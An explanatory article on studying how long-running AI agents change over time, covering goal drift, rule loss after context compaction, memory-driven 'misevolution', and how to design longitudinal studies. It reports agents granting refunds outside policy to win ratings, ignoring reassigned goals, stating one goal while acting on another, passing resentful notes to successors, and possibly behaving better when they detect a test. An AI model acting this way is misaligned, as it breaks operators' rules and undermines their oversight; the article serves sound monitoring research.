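# Longitudinal behavioural analysis: detecting new capabilities and strategies in long-running AI systems

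## What is longitudinal behavioural analysis of an AI system?

Longitudinal behavioural analysis is the study of how an AI system's behaviour changes over days, weeks or months of operation. Researchers repeat the same measurements at intervals to find out whether the behaviour has changed, and they read the system's records closely to learn what it now does differently. Suppose a shop puts an AI agent in charge of complaints after tests in which it granted refunds only where the shop's policy allowed them. The tests didn't check whether it would offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. The agent keeps notes on past complaints and customer ratings. Three months later, it still closes complaints quickly and earns good ratings, but it now earns them by offering these unrequested refunds.

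Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated something close to this invented shop in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored its experiences. Every ten rounds, the team gave it ten test queries. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The team found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and then begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The demonstration is small, with one scenario, one underlying model and so few queries that a single one can move the score by ten percentage points. The logs also only suggest a cause, and establishing it would require running the same 100 rounds again without that refund. A similar pattern appears in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for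 harm that comes from agents' memories, which includes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for the goods.

### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An instance is one running copy of the system, with its own history, and a provider may run very many instances at once. Each instance works in sessions. A session is a stretch of interaction within one context window, which is the text that a model can take into account at once.

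An agent keeps nothing from a session after it ends except what it has written to persistent memory, which is stored text it can read in later sessions. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, the agent's model never changes, but the scaffold provides four extra tools to search, create, enrich and rate memories. Memories reach the model only when the agent decides to search for them.

The main evidence is the transcript, which records one run's messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. How much of this counts as behaviour is partly the researcher's choice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies examine only the final output, while others also examine the intermediate steps.

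Researchers look in the transcripts for changes in capability, propensity and strategy. A capability is what a system can do when given the means and a reason to do it. A propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. The shop's agent could issue refunds from the start, so its propensity changed but its capability did not. A strategy is a recurring way of pursuing a goal that an observer can distinguish from other ways.

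Strategies are easy to miss because different ones can lead to the same result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. In their formal version of the point, M is the score, and π_A and π_B are the policies of two agents, meaning their rules for choosing actions. If M(π_A) = M(π_B) although the agents differ in some property that matters, then M does not identify that property, and researchers need a further test that uses the actions themselves.

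Cherep and colleagues compare two agents, but the same reasoning applies to one agent at two dates. The shop's figures for closed complaints and customer ratings could stay the same while the agent switched from one method to another. Steady success rates are therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, which is why longitudinal work needs close reading as well as repeated measurement.

### Why one test before release seemed to be enough

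The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Freezing means the provider stops changing them. A frozen model learns nothing from its users, and a given input produces the same probability distribution over outputs at any time and for every customer.

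An unchanged model given the same input produces the same distribution of outputs, though individual outputs can differ because the model draws its answers partly at random. If it refuses a request 98 times in 100 at release, it will refuse it at that rate a year later. Evaluators could therefore test the model once and expect their report to hold until the provider issued a new version. They might have chosen the wrong test questions, but their results didn't go out of date just because time had passed.

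Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that this assumption is failing. By continual learning they mean that a deployed system adapts to experience automatically, and they distinguish levels according to where the adaptation sits:

- In-context learning (CL1): the system accumulates information over the turns of a session, answers differently because of it, and loses it when the session ends.
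- Storage-based learning (CL2): the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based learning (CL3): experience changes the system's own parameters after deployment, usually the model's weights but in some designs the agent's architecture.

The levels can occur together. In-context and storage-based adaptation are already widely used, in chat applications with memory and in agents that edit their own files, whereas changing weights after deployment is mostly a research topic. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for testing service agents, divides storage-based adaptation into updates to memory, knowledge, rules, skills and workflows, which an agent may make after an episode of work without any change to the model.

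Researchers disagree somewhat over whether stored memory belongs on the list. The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights and treats memory as lookup, because an operator can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference is a good reason to worry more about weights, but a study of behaviour should still include memory, because the refund agent of Shao and colleagues went wrong through its stored experiences alone. The essay's author, Fazl Barez, later co-wrote the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which includes memory.

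### The state and the profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues express all this with one formula. They give a system an internal state z, which takes in whatever earlier experience may have left behind: previous inputs and outputs, memories, weights, settings. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for any possible output and the bar means "given". After each turn an update rule forms the next state from the current one, using the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system z keeps its initial value, z₀, so the distribution is always p(· | z₀, x) and depends on nothing but the input. This is the old assumption in symbols.

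An evaluation before release estimates p(· | z₀, x) for some sample of inputs. A customer in month three meets p(· | z, x) instead, with a z that reflects three months of other people's complaints. And there are many values of z. Two instances that were identical at release see different users, tasks and tool results, so their states move apart, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the path that a system takes a trajectory. (The word is a trap for anyone who reads around in this literature, since many papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, use it for the steps of a single run. "Instance" is another: in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) it means a single problem in a test.)

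The formula allows the output to depend on z but does not specify how strongly. A note with a customer's name in it changes z but leaves nearly every answer the same, while a note that refunds bring good ratings could change hundreds of answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues cited models of the time that lose accuracy or become less cautious over a long session. For storage and weights, they argued partly by analogy with cases in which developers had deliberately trained a model further and got unwanted side effects. Experiments on drift (gradual change) and shifts (changes that researchers can date to a short interval) are needed to measure how large the changes are in practice.

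Nobody can usefully track z itself, because it has an enormous number of dimensions, most of them correspond to no recognisable feature of behaviour, and the state of one system is not comparable with that of another. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, so they describe a person by traits, which are fairly stable and apply across many situations, rather than by a full list of genes and past experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise summarise z in a few dimensions, which they call the behavioural profile, b. Some of these dimensions are capabilities, such as how many steps ahead the system can plan, and others are propensities, such as how often it refuses a harmful request or how honest it is.

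The profile leaves out some things that affect behaviour, including particular facts, such as a customer's billing record, and affordances, which are the tools and permissions that a deployment provides. An agent can therefore do new damage once it has access to the payments system, even if its profile hasn't changed. The paper acknowledges that no profile predicts behaviour completely, because nobody can fully define the traits and because outputs are partly random. A profile is also limited to the dimensions that somebody thought to include. If the shop had measured only politeness, speed and knowledge of the catalogue, its agent's profile would have shown no change.

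### What "the system changed" can mean

Users of commercial models often report that a system has changed, usually for the worse. The newsletter post *Revisiting "Intelligence Drift"* collects these complaints and possible explanations for them. Providers may compress their models to save money, or keep adjusting them after release. The tasks may become less like the model's training data. Or the model may not have changed at all, and users may notice more of its faults the longer they use it. The complaints alone are not enough to show which explanation is right, and an investigator has to separate at least three kinds of event.

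The provider may have replaced the model or altered the scaffold. In the notation above, z jumps because of a decision made outside the system, often for every instance at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count this as continual learning, since the system did not adapt to anything. Outsiders may struggle to rule out such a change because providers disclose little about how often they update their models.

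The instance may have accumulated experience. In that case, the system's own update rule changes z, and does so differently in each instance. A long history does not prove that this has happened. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that many tests supply a ready-made history followed by questions about it. These tests can show that a system remembers and uses what it received, but showing that it learned something requires feedback during the test, better behaviour afterwards, and a matched comparison.

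Alternatively, the surroundings may have changed while the system stayed the same, so that z is constant but the inputs x, or the consequences of the outputs, are new. *The agent unconscious*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an agent that kept sending purchase requests to two directors who had left the company. The requests sat unread for weeks because the agent was following its approval rules exactly, and those rules were months out of date. The story is plausible, but the post does not name the company, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

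Running the original test tasks on a fresh copy of the system with an empty memory helps to tell these events apart. If the fresh copy no longer performs as the system did at release, the provider has probably changed something. If it performs as before but the long-running instance does not, the instance's experience is the likely cause. If both perform as before, the cause may be in the instance's surroundings, or the change may be in behaviour that the test tasks do not cover.

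These distinctions are less clear in real deployments. The support agent in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) keeps nothing between sessions except the short-term context that a conversation needs. Lessons from use reach it only through numbered versions of prompts and other components, which must pass an evaluation before release. This cycle typically runs weekly, so experience changes the system through a series of small, dated releases that can be reversed. An agent can also alter its surroundings, and so its own inputs. If the shop's agent gives refunds freely, word may spread, and more people will write in hoping for one. Their requests then become part of the agent's experience.

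### Three designs

Studies of change over time come in three broad designs, and they answer different questions:

- Successive models on the same tasks: a laboratory gives each new release the same two hundred programming problems.
- The same instances measured repeatedly: Shao and colleagues put ten queries to their service agent every ten rounds.
- Continuous observation of one case: a researcher reads everything that a single shop-keeping agent does for a month.

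Comparing successive models tracks what providers do but reveals nothing about the effects of experience, because each model starts the tasks with none. Repeated measurement of the same instances can detect these effects and, with enough instances, show how common they are, but only on tasks the researchers chose beforehand. Continuous observation is the best way to find behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and it preserves the order of events, but one case cannot show what usually happens. The refund experiment combined designs. Repeated queries placed the collapse within a span of ten rounds, and the logs for those rounds then pointed to a particular refund.

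Studies of learning agents involve a trade-off between control and realism. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that fixed sequences of tasks allow controlled comparisons, whereas environments that never reset expose an agent to the consequences of its own earlier actions. A researcher studying how three months of work change an agent needs some control and some realism.

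### From animal behaviour to machine behaviour

The practice of watching one individual for a long time where it lives comes from the field study of animals. Ethology, the biological study of behaviour, took its modern form in the 1930s with Nikolaas Tinbergen, Konrad Lorenz and Karl von Frisch. In 1963 Tinbergen set out four questions to ask about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquired it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. To understand a bird's song, for instance, a biologist needs to know both what the bird learned when young and the history of its species.

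In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying AI systems in the same way. They argued that the people who build such systems mostly measure whether they perform their intended task, and that this is the wrong way to find out how they behave among people and other machines. Even access to the source code may not be enough to predict what a system will do. They applied Tinbergen's questions to machines, and the one about acquisition, which they call development, is the basis of longitudinal analysis. A machine's behaviour may develop through its designers' choices and later upgrades, through its training data, or through its own experience. Their example of the last is a trading program that picks up odd short-term strategies from its past actions and the market's response. They also distinguished studies that compare many machines under one condition from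 studies that follow a single machine across conditions, and they listed how a machine's behaviour progresses over time among the questions for the second kind.

Later researchers extended the programme to agents built on language models. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviours such as negotiation seldom come from the model alone and arise once a scaffold adds memory, planning and tools. Cherep and colleagues go further and treat the agent and its environment together as the unit of study. They also repeat two cautions from the study of animals. Conwy Lloyd Morgan held that nobody should credit an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one explains what it did, and the same caution applies when an agent appears to have invented a clever strategy. Frans de Waal warned against treating a failure to find an ability as proof that the animal lacks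 it.

AI systems can change much more abruptly than animals, which affects how they have to be studied. Animals pass on their traits slowly, from parents to offspring, whereas a software update, as Rahwan and colleagues note, can spread one change in a driverless car's behaviour to millions of cars at once. A researcher observing a commercial AI agent over time therefore has to check whether the system has been replaced or updated, a concern that an ethologist returning to a gull colony does not have, and record which version of the model and scaffold was running with each observation.

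## What changes in an AI system that keeps running?

As long as a provider doesn't change a model's weights, only changes in its input text can change its behaviour. For an agent that runs for months, this text changes every day as the current session grows longer, summaries replace older parts of the session, notes accumulate in persistent memory, and operators edit prompts and delete files. Each of these changes can affect behaviour in a different way and at a different speed.

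### A growing record outweighs the instructions

At the start of a session, the model reads little besides its instructions. Each step then adds an observation, an action and a result, and the model rereads the whole record before it acts again. After dozens of steps, tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) follow the few lines of instructions, and most of them show an agent behaving in one particular way. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, so a long run of similar actions makes another similar action more likely. This becomes a problem when the situation calls for a different action.

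Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. Goal drift is their term for an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. The agent manages a portfolio with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some stocks serve that goal, and others serve a competing goal, profit. In one version, news articles and emails from stakeholders argue for the competing goal but don't order the agent to adopt it. In another, the instructions tell the agent to pursue profit until the firm's assets pass a certain value, then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 steps, each representing one quarter of trading.

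The team scored each run against a baseline run in which nothing pushed the agent away from its goal. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same share in the test run, then

GD_actions = φ_b − φ_e

with a floor of zero. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score covers inaction, meaning the stocks from the temporary phase that the agent should have sold but still holds at the end.

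The four models dated from 2024. When the prompt only stated profit as the goal, thirty steps of pressure produced scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. Adding a few sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal removed most of the drift. Even with the firmer wording, though, agents drifted when they had to switch goals after a temporary phase, and they drifted more the longer that phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better, and in 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. But after 64 steps of chasing profit, with emails urging it to continue, it failed to sell most of what it had bought, which gave it an inaction score of 0.72.

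Length alone does not explain these results. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, the models drifted much less, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures to sell. When they emptied the context, removing the record of past actions, but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer rose with the length of the phase. When they instead replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of these meaningless examples, as expected if the models were copying the record. They call this last result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test with the emptied context is better evidence that the record contributes to the drift.

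An agent that copies its own earlier actions can end up behaving in extreme ways. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple balancing tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. In one task, the agent had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 while random events nudged them up and down. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity although it was already above target. By step 96, that quantity was 232 too high. In another run, the model raised the amount it added by five units nearly every time and finished almost 11,000 above target. A different task rewarded collecting two goods evenly. In one run of that task, Claude 3.5 Haiku took ten of one good and none of the other at every step from step 11 to the end.

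Both models could keep a single quantity on target without much difficulty. When they failed with two objectives, it was often after a long stretch of sensible behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures by reading logs and give no overall failure rates, so their results don't establish how often such failures happen, only that they can. The models may have imitated their own earlier actions, or training may have left them with a habit of maximising whatever they can, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

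All of these models are now outdated. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. During thirty steps of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted. Each newer model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the history was longer and included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

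The newer models therefore seldom begin to drift in this environment, but several of them continue drift that is already in the record they inherit. An operator creates this situation by putting a new model into a running agent that keeps its old history. The effect varies with the task: when agents had to decide the order of the queue in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered from the inherited record. These results don't show how newer models would do on the balancing tasks, because in the trading test an agent has to choose one goal over another rather than balance two.

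### Compaction removes a rule

When the record approaches the context window's limit, the scaffold has a model summarise the older part and replaces that part with the summary. The summary is supposed to keep what the task needs, but a standing rule, such as never to email a contract outside the company, takes up space and may have nothing to do with the current step. If the summary omits the rule, the model can no longer read it, and a request it refused earlier now looks acceptable.

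*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect. An opinion column in the business newspaper Mint reports that a test of 1,323 episodes found violations rising from zero to 30% after compaction. The percentages are right, but the 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions. The rise from zero to 30% comes from comparing 189 episodes in which the agent could read the rule in full with 189 in which it worked from a summary.

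Each episode states a rule, adds a stretch of harmless work and ends with a request whose obvious fulfilment would break the rule. A program then checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, for instance an outside address, so nobody has to interpret the outcome. Chen defines the decay as

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

where v is the probability that model M breaks the rule, H is the history that contains the rule, C(H) is the compacted history, and r is the final request, which is the same in both cases.

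None of the seven models broke a rule that it could still read in the full history. After one compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it in 59% of episodes, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Qwen3.6-27B in 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. The average violation rate was 47% in episodes that never stated a rule, so on average a stated rule still reduced violations after compaction.

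Two further tests show that the failure comes from the summary. When Chen cut the rule out of a summary by hand, GLM-5.1 broke it in 60% of episodes, and when Chen put the rule back, the rate returned to zero. Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 episodes (7%) after its own summaries and in 8 of 15 (53%) after DeepSeek's. These samples are small, but the direction is clear enough. GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because of how it summarises, and it was no better than other models at following the rule once the summary left it out.

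Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as spending limits and approved server regions, but by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not reading out secret keys, which models often follow without instruction. An agent can therefore lose the rules its operator cares about and still pass a standard safety test. Rules in the system message, which many scaffolds exempt from compaction, did not decay. Restoring the rule word for word after every compaction also brought violations down to zero, using about 47 tokens.

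The 30% figure comes from a test in which Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. In a separate comparison, violations fell from 28% with a 15-word summary budget to 7% with a 300-word budget. A deployment with longer summaries should lose fewer rules each time it compacts its history, but it may compact many times. In Chen's test, four rounds of compaction raised violations from zero to 78%.

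*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar contrast across five models. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the limits on what the agent was allowed to do and 87% when it omitted them. The researchers chose what each summary kept, so the 87% measures what happens when the limits are missing, not how often ordinary summaries lose them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) documents the same failure for side conditions users attach to a task, including in an experiment with an email inbox.

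### Memory repeats what it stores

Persistent memory can carry a pattern from one session into the next. After finishing a task, the agent stores a record of it, often with a rating. When a similar task arrives, a search brings that record into the context, and the model tends to do what the record shows, much as it continues a pattern within a session. The agent stores the new result too, so the next search finds two examples instead of one.

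According to the column in Mint, researchers call this "experience following". It helps when the stored case was a good one, which is why companies pay for agents with memory, and does harm when the stored case contained a mistake. Agents did better when they were selective about which memories they added and deleted than when they let the store grow. The column also describes how an agent can treat a preference that a user stated once, such as for a cheap option, more like a standing instruction. Researchers scanned 6,062 tools that agents can call and found 608 with settings that a remembered preference could influence in this way. Those tools are exposed to the problem but have not necessarily gone wrong. The column does not name the studies it draws on.

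Shao and colleagues give a more direct demonstration with a refund agent that copied one well-rated refund. Ratings make memory riskier than a long session because they favour whatever customers reward, even when it breaks the shop's policy.

### Similar memories and outdated facts

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, offer the broadest test of what accumulated memory does to an agent. They use "aging" for the loss of reliability over an agent's working life and divide it into four kinds:

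- Compression: a summary loses a detail that a later question needs.
- Interference: similar entries in memory crowd out the right one.
- Revision: a fact changes, and the agent goes on using the old value or miscalculates the new one.
- Maintenance: a routine operation on the agent, such as clearing its history, breaks something that worked.

The AgingBench benchmark tests agents in simulated deployments, for instance as a personal assistant that tracks a user's budgets and preferences. It covers seven scenarios, 14 models and about 400 runs of 8 to 200 sessions each, though most of the main comparison uses runs of 8 to 12 sessions.

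Interference is the least obvious of the four because it can occur even when the memory store is complete and correct. Suppose a user has a dining budget of $309 and a travel budget of $450. With only these two entries in memory, the agent will easily find the right one. After some months, the store holds dozens of budgets for different trips, people and projects. A search returns only the closest few matches, so it may miss the right entry, or return it alongside near-duplicates and the model may pick the wrong one.

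From the outside, nobody can tell whether the agent never wrote the fact down, failed to find it, or found it and didn't use it. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask each question under three conditions: with the agent working normally, with a perfect search of the agent's own memory, and with the correct facts placed directly in the context. If the agent's accuracy under these conditions is A₁, A₂ and A₃, the total error splits into three parts:

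1 − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (1 − A₃)

The terms on the right are the errors of reading, writing and use. For example, a hypothetical agent might score 40%, 50% and 90%. Perfect search would raise its score by only 10 percentage points, while 40 points depend on what it wrote down, so a better search tool would help little. Zhu and colleagues treat the split as a guide to fixing the agent and do not claim that it always identifies a single cause.

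Agents built on newer models resisted interference better. When agents managed their own files, GPT-4o mini scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93, but the two ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Larger models showed no consistent advantage at keeping a running total, such as a budget, through a series of changes, where one missed change makes every later answer wrong. Agents that kept their own files also tended to store more than they could recall. They searched more before correct answers than before wrong ones, which suggests that they often stopped looking too early.

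The most important finding for monitoring is that the personal assistant broke almost no explicit constraints during the run, even as it became less accurate at reproducing them. It still discussed budgets sensibly after the actual amounts had disappeared from its memory. A monitor that only counted violations would have missed this decline.

This seems to conflict with Chen's result, where compaction led to many violations. The tests probably explain the difference. Chen ended every episode with a request that invited a violation, and the short summaries often lost the rule. In AgingBench, the gist of a constraint seems to have survived even when its exact value was lost, and a general sense that the user is on a budget may be enough to avoid clear violations. Neither paper tests this explanation. In either case, a count of violations in ordinary work would be a poor measure of which rules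 the agent still had.

### Maintenance and updates

Operators also change agents deliberately by clearing old history, rewriting summaries, moving files, editing prompts and replacing models. A single change can affect everything the agent has stored.

Zhu and colleagues inserted such events into their runs at known points and compared scores before and after. Clearing the history lowered recall by 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B and by 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, but changed it little for other models. Moving the workspace to a new arrangement lowered scores by between 0.10 and 0.21 for agents built on Claude models. The largest drop, 0.50, occurred in a Gemma 4 agent that took particular care to preserve details in its summaries. It had probably kept more in memory than the others, so it had more to lose.

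Editing a prompt can also change an agent's behaviour less than the prompt's author expects. In another of their trading experiments, Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make lowering emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did so with reasoning switched on.

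Conversely, Chen's exchange of summaries shows that behaviour can change unexpectedly even when the acting model stays the same. If an operator has a different model write the summaries, perhaps to save money, the acting model could break more rules.

### Changed words and changed actions

The experiments so far measured what agents did or whether their answers were correct. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall and Nguyen, 2026) looked at what agents wrote about their work. Hall and Nguyen told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. Half of the agents received clear feedback and quick acceptance. The other half went through five or six rounds of revision, in which the manager rejected adequate work without explaining what was wrong. They also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether low performers might be shut down and replaced.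 They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without pushing a political view in any of the prompts.

After the repetitive work, agents were sometimes more inclined to doubt the legitimacy of the system they worked in. When the researchers asked them to write instructions for future agents, some passed the attitude on. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in one note, "remember the feeling of having no voice". Hall and Nguyen think the models act out roles learned from the many people who have written about bad jobs, and do not claim that the agents are conscious.

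Such an agent does not necessarily work differently, since other experiments show that an agent's words are an imperfect guide to its actions. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run which goal it was following, and the answers broadly matched the drift scores. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, even in the condition where most of its portfolio was still in stocks it should have sold. Menon and colleagues also saw agents whose messages agreed with the assigned goal while their investments did not. The reverse may also happen, so an agent that complains about its manager may go on writing good summaries.

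The notes could affect later behaviour most directly, because a future session may read them. A direct test would give one fresh copy of an agent such a note and another copy a neutral note, and compare the quality of their work and what they refuse to do. Without that comparison, the result shows only that what agents tend to write changes under certain conditions. It also comes from comparing separate sessions that were treated differently, so it does not show how one agent's views develop over months.

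### Gradual drift and abrupt shifts

A January 2026 paper on "agent drift" proposes its own taxonomy of these changes, but it is based on simulation rather than observed deployments. The experiments above also took place in simulated settings, though with real models. They show that the mechanisms exist, but not how common each one is in practice.

Zhu and colleagues separate aging that comes from accumulation, which tends to be gradual, from aging that follows an event. Most of the evidence fits that division, with some complications:

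| Mechanism | Usual course | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growing record | Gradual, sometimes with a clear turning point | Drift rose with the length of the temporary phase in the trading test; one balancing run went wrong from step 42 |
| Compaction | Abrupt when a rule disappears, gradual when details wear away | One compaction was enough to cause violations; the assistant's accuracy fell over several sessions |
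| Repetition from memory | Gradual or abrupt | The refund agent changed within ten rounds, after one rewarded case |
| Interference | Gradual | Each similar entry makes the right one a little harder to find |
| Changed facts | Abrupt at the missed change, then lasting | One missed change makes every later total wrong |
| Maintenance and updates | Abrupt, at a time the operator knows | Recall fell directly after clear-outs and file moves |

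An average over many runs can make an abrupt change look gradual. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, the share of violations rose steadily over four rounds because different agents lost rules, such as the ban on outside emails, at different times. An individual agent loses such a rule in a single compaction, when the new summary omits it. An investigator who saw only the average would conclude that agents gradually become less obedient, but one agent's successive summaries would show which compaction removed the rule.

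## How is a long-running study set up?

Researchers have to plan most of a long-running study before it starts, because in week nine they can't go back to measure how an agent behaved in week one or compare summaries that nobody saved. Suppose a team wants to know whether twelve weeks of work change how an agent like the shop's applies a refund policy. The team runs eight instances and gives each one the same probe battery every week. The battery is a fixed set of 50 short test cases, such as a customer who wants a refund two days after the deadline. The score is the percentage of probes on which the agent follows the policy.

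### Instances and duration

The team will collect 400 answers a week, but it has only eight cases, because all the answers from one instance reflect the same history. If an instance stores a note that refunds bring good ratings, that one note may cause errors on twenty probes. More probes would measure each instance more precisely without showing how often instances go wrong. What counts as a case also depends on where experience accumulates. If all eight instances wrote to one shared memory, a bad note from any of them could reach the rest, and the team would have only one case.

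Eight instances are enough to find a common change but not a rare one. If one instance in ten went badly wrong within twelve weeks, there would still be a 43% chance that none of the eight did (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a system that learns may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into depending on where it starts and what happens to it. No number of runs that end well can rule out a bad attractor, although a single run that ends in one is enough to prove that it exists. They take the idea of attractors from the mathematics of dynamical systems and consider it plausible for AI agents, but they don't measure how often agents behave this way.

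The study also has to last long enough for the suspected mechanism to act. Shao and colleagues' refund agent behaved about as safely as before for 50 rounds, so anyone who ended the study there would have concluded that the agent was stable. It is better to measure a study's length in sessions, compactions and stored memories than in calendar time, because an agent that handles two complaints a week accumulates very little in twelve weeks.

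Counting the agent's own actions can mislead too. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple task doesn't become a long one because an agent keeps failing at one part and takes 50 actions. They instead measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200.

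### Varied surroundings and fixed tests

Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks step by step and collected more than 3,100 runs in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Agents started to fail at different task lengths in different domains. A robot agent that reliably moved one cube could fail completely when the task needed three steps in a row, while web agents often completed three-step tasks. A researcher who tested only the web agents would therefore have overestimated how many steps the robot agents could handle.

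Changes over months may also depend on the surroundings, so the team puts two instances in each of four simulated shops. The shops differ in what they sell and in how generously customers rate an agent that gives refunds. If the agents grow lax only in the shops where refunds earn high ratings, the ratings are the likely cause. If they grow lax in every shop, the team has to look for something the shops have in common. Comparing the two instances in each shop also gives a rough idea of how far agents drift apart when they start in identical conditions.

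To learn whether a change generalises, the team has to test the agent outside the setting where the change arose. For example, it could give an agent from the clothes shop a dispute about a furniture warranty. If the agent is lax only about returned clothes, it has probably learned something about that shop. If it also waives delivery fees and hands out discounts on furniture, its propensity has changed more broadly.

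The battery, however, has to stay the same, as do the scoring rules and any judge model (an AI model that grades the answers). If the team wrote harder probes in week six, a lower score could come from the probes rather than from a change in the agent. A starting score of around 80% is convenient because it leaves room for the score to rise or fall. If the agent starts at 100%, the battery cannot register an improvement. The team can add a few new cases each week to look for changes that the battery misses, provided it reports the results for those cases separately.

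### Testing an agent without teaching it

A test can change the agent it measures. If the agent remembers Monday's 50 odd customers, they have become part of its experience. To deal with this, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", in which several copies of a system work in parallel through long series of sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, which lets them give every copy the same experience or deliberately put the copies under pressure. They can instead use simulated users who react to what the system does, which is more realistic but gives each copy a different history. They can also let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from a fixed rule, a simulated person or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the sandbox suspends learning while evaluators measure the system's capabilities and propensities. The results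 show how its behavioural profile changes over time, and might also be used to train models that predict those changes. The paper doesn't report on a working sandbox.

Evaluators can stop an agent from learning through its persistent memory during testing by blocking writes to it. Learning within the current session is harder to prevent, because the model would still have the first nine probes in its context when it received the tenth. The team therefore runs each probe on a separate fork, which is a copy of the instance's saved state, and deletes the fork afterwards. The original instance continues with no trace of the test in its record. Testing eight instances with 50 probes each takes 400 forks a week.

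A fork has to include everything that could affect the agent's answer: the agent's session record, memory store, files and settings. It also needs simulated tools, because a fork connected to the real payments system could issue real refunds. However, if the agent notices that the tools are simulated, it may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### Reset copies and matched controls

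Forks show how the running instances behave in week twelve, but they can't show why this differs from week one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that the behaviour of the same API endpoint (the address through which other software reaches a model) had completely reversed when researchers tested it again two months later. Researchers following a long-running agent at that address could easily have attributed the reversal to the agent's experience. Our team therefore also gives the battery to freshly reset copies, which have no memory or session history, on the same day each week.

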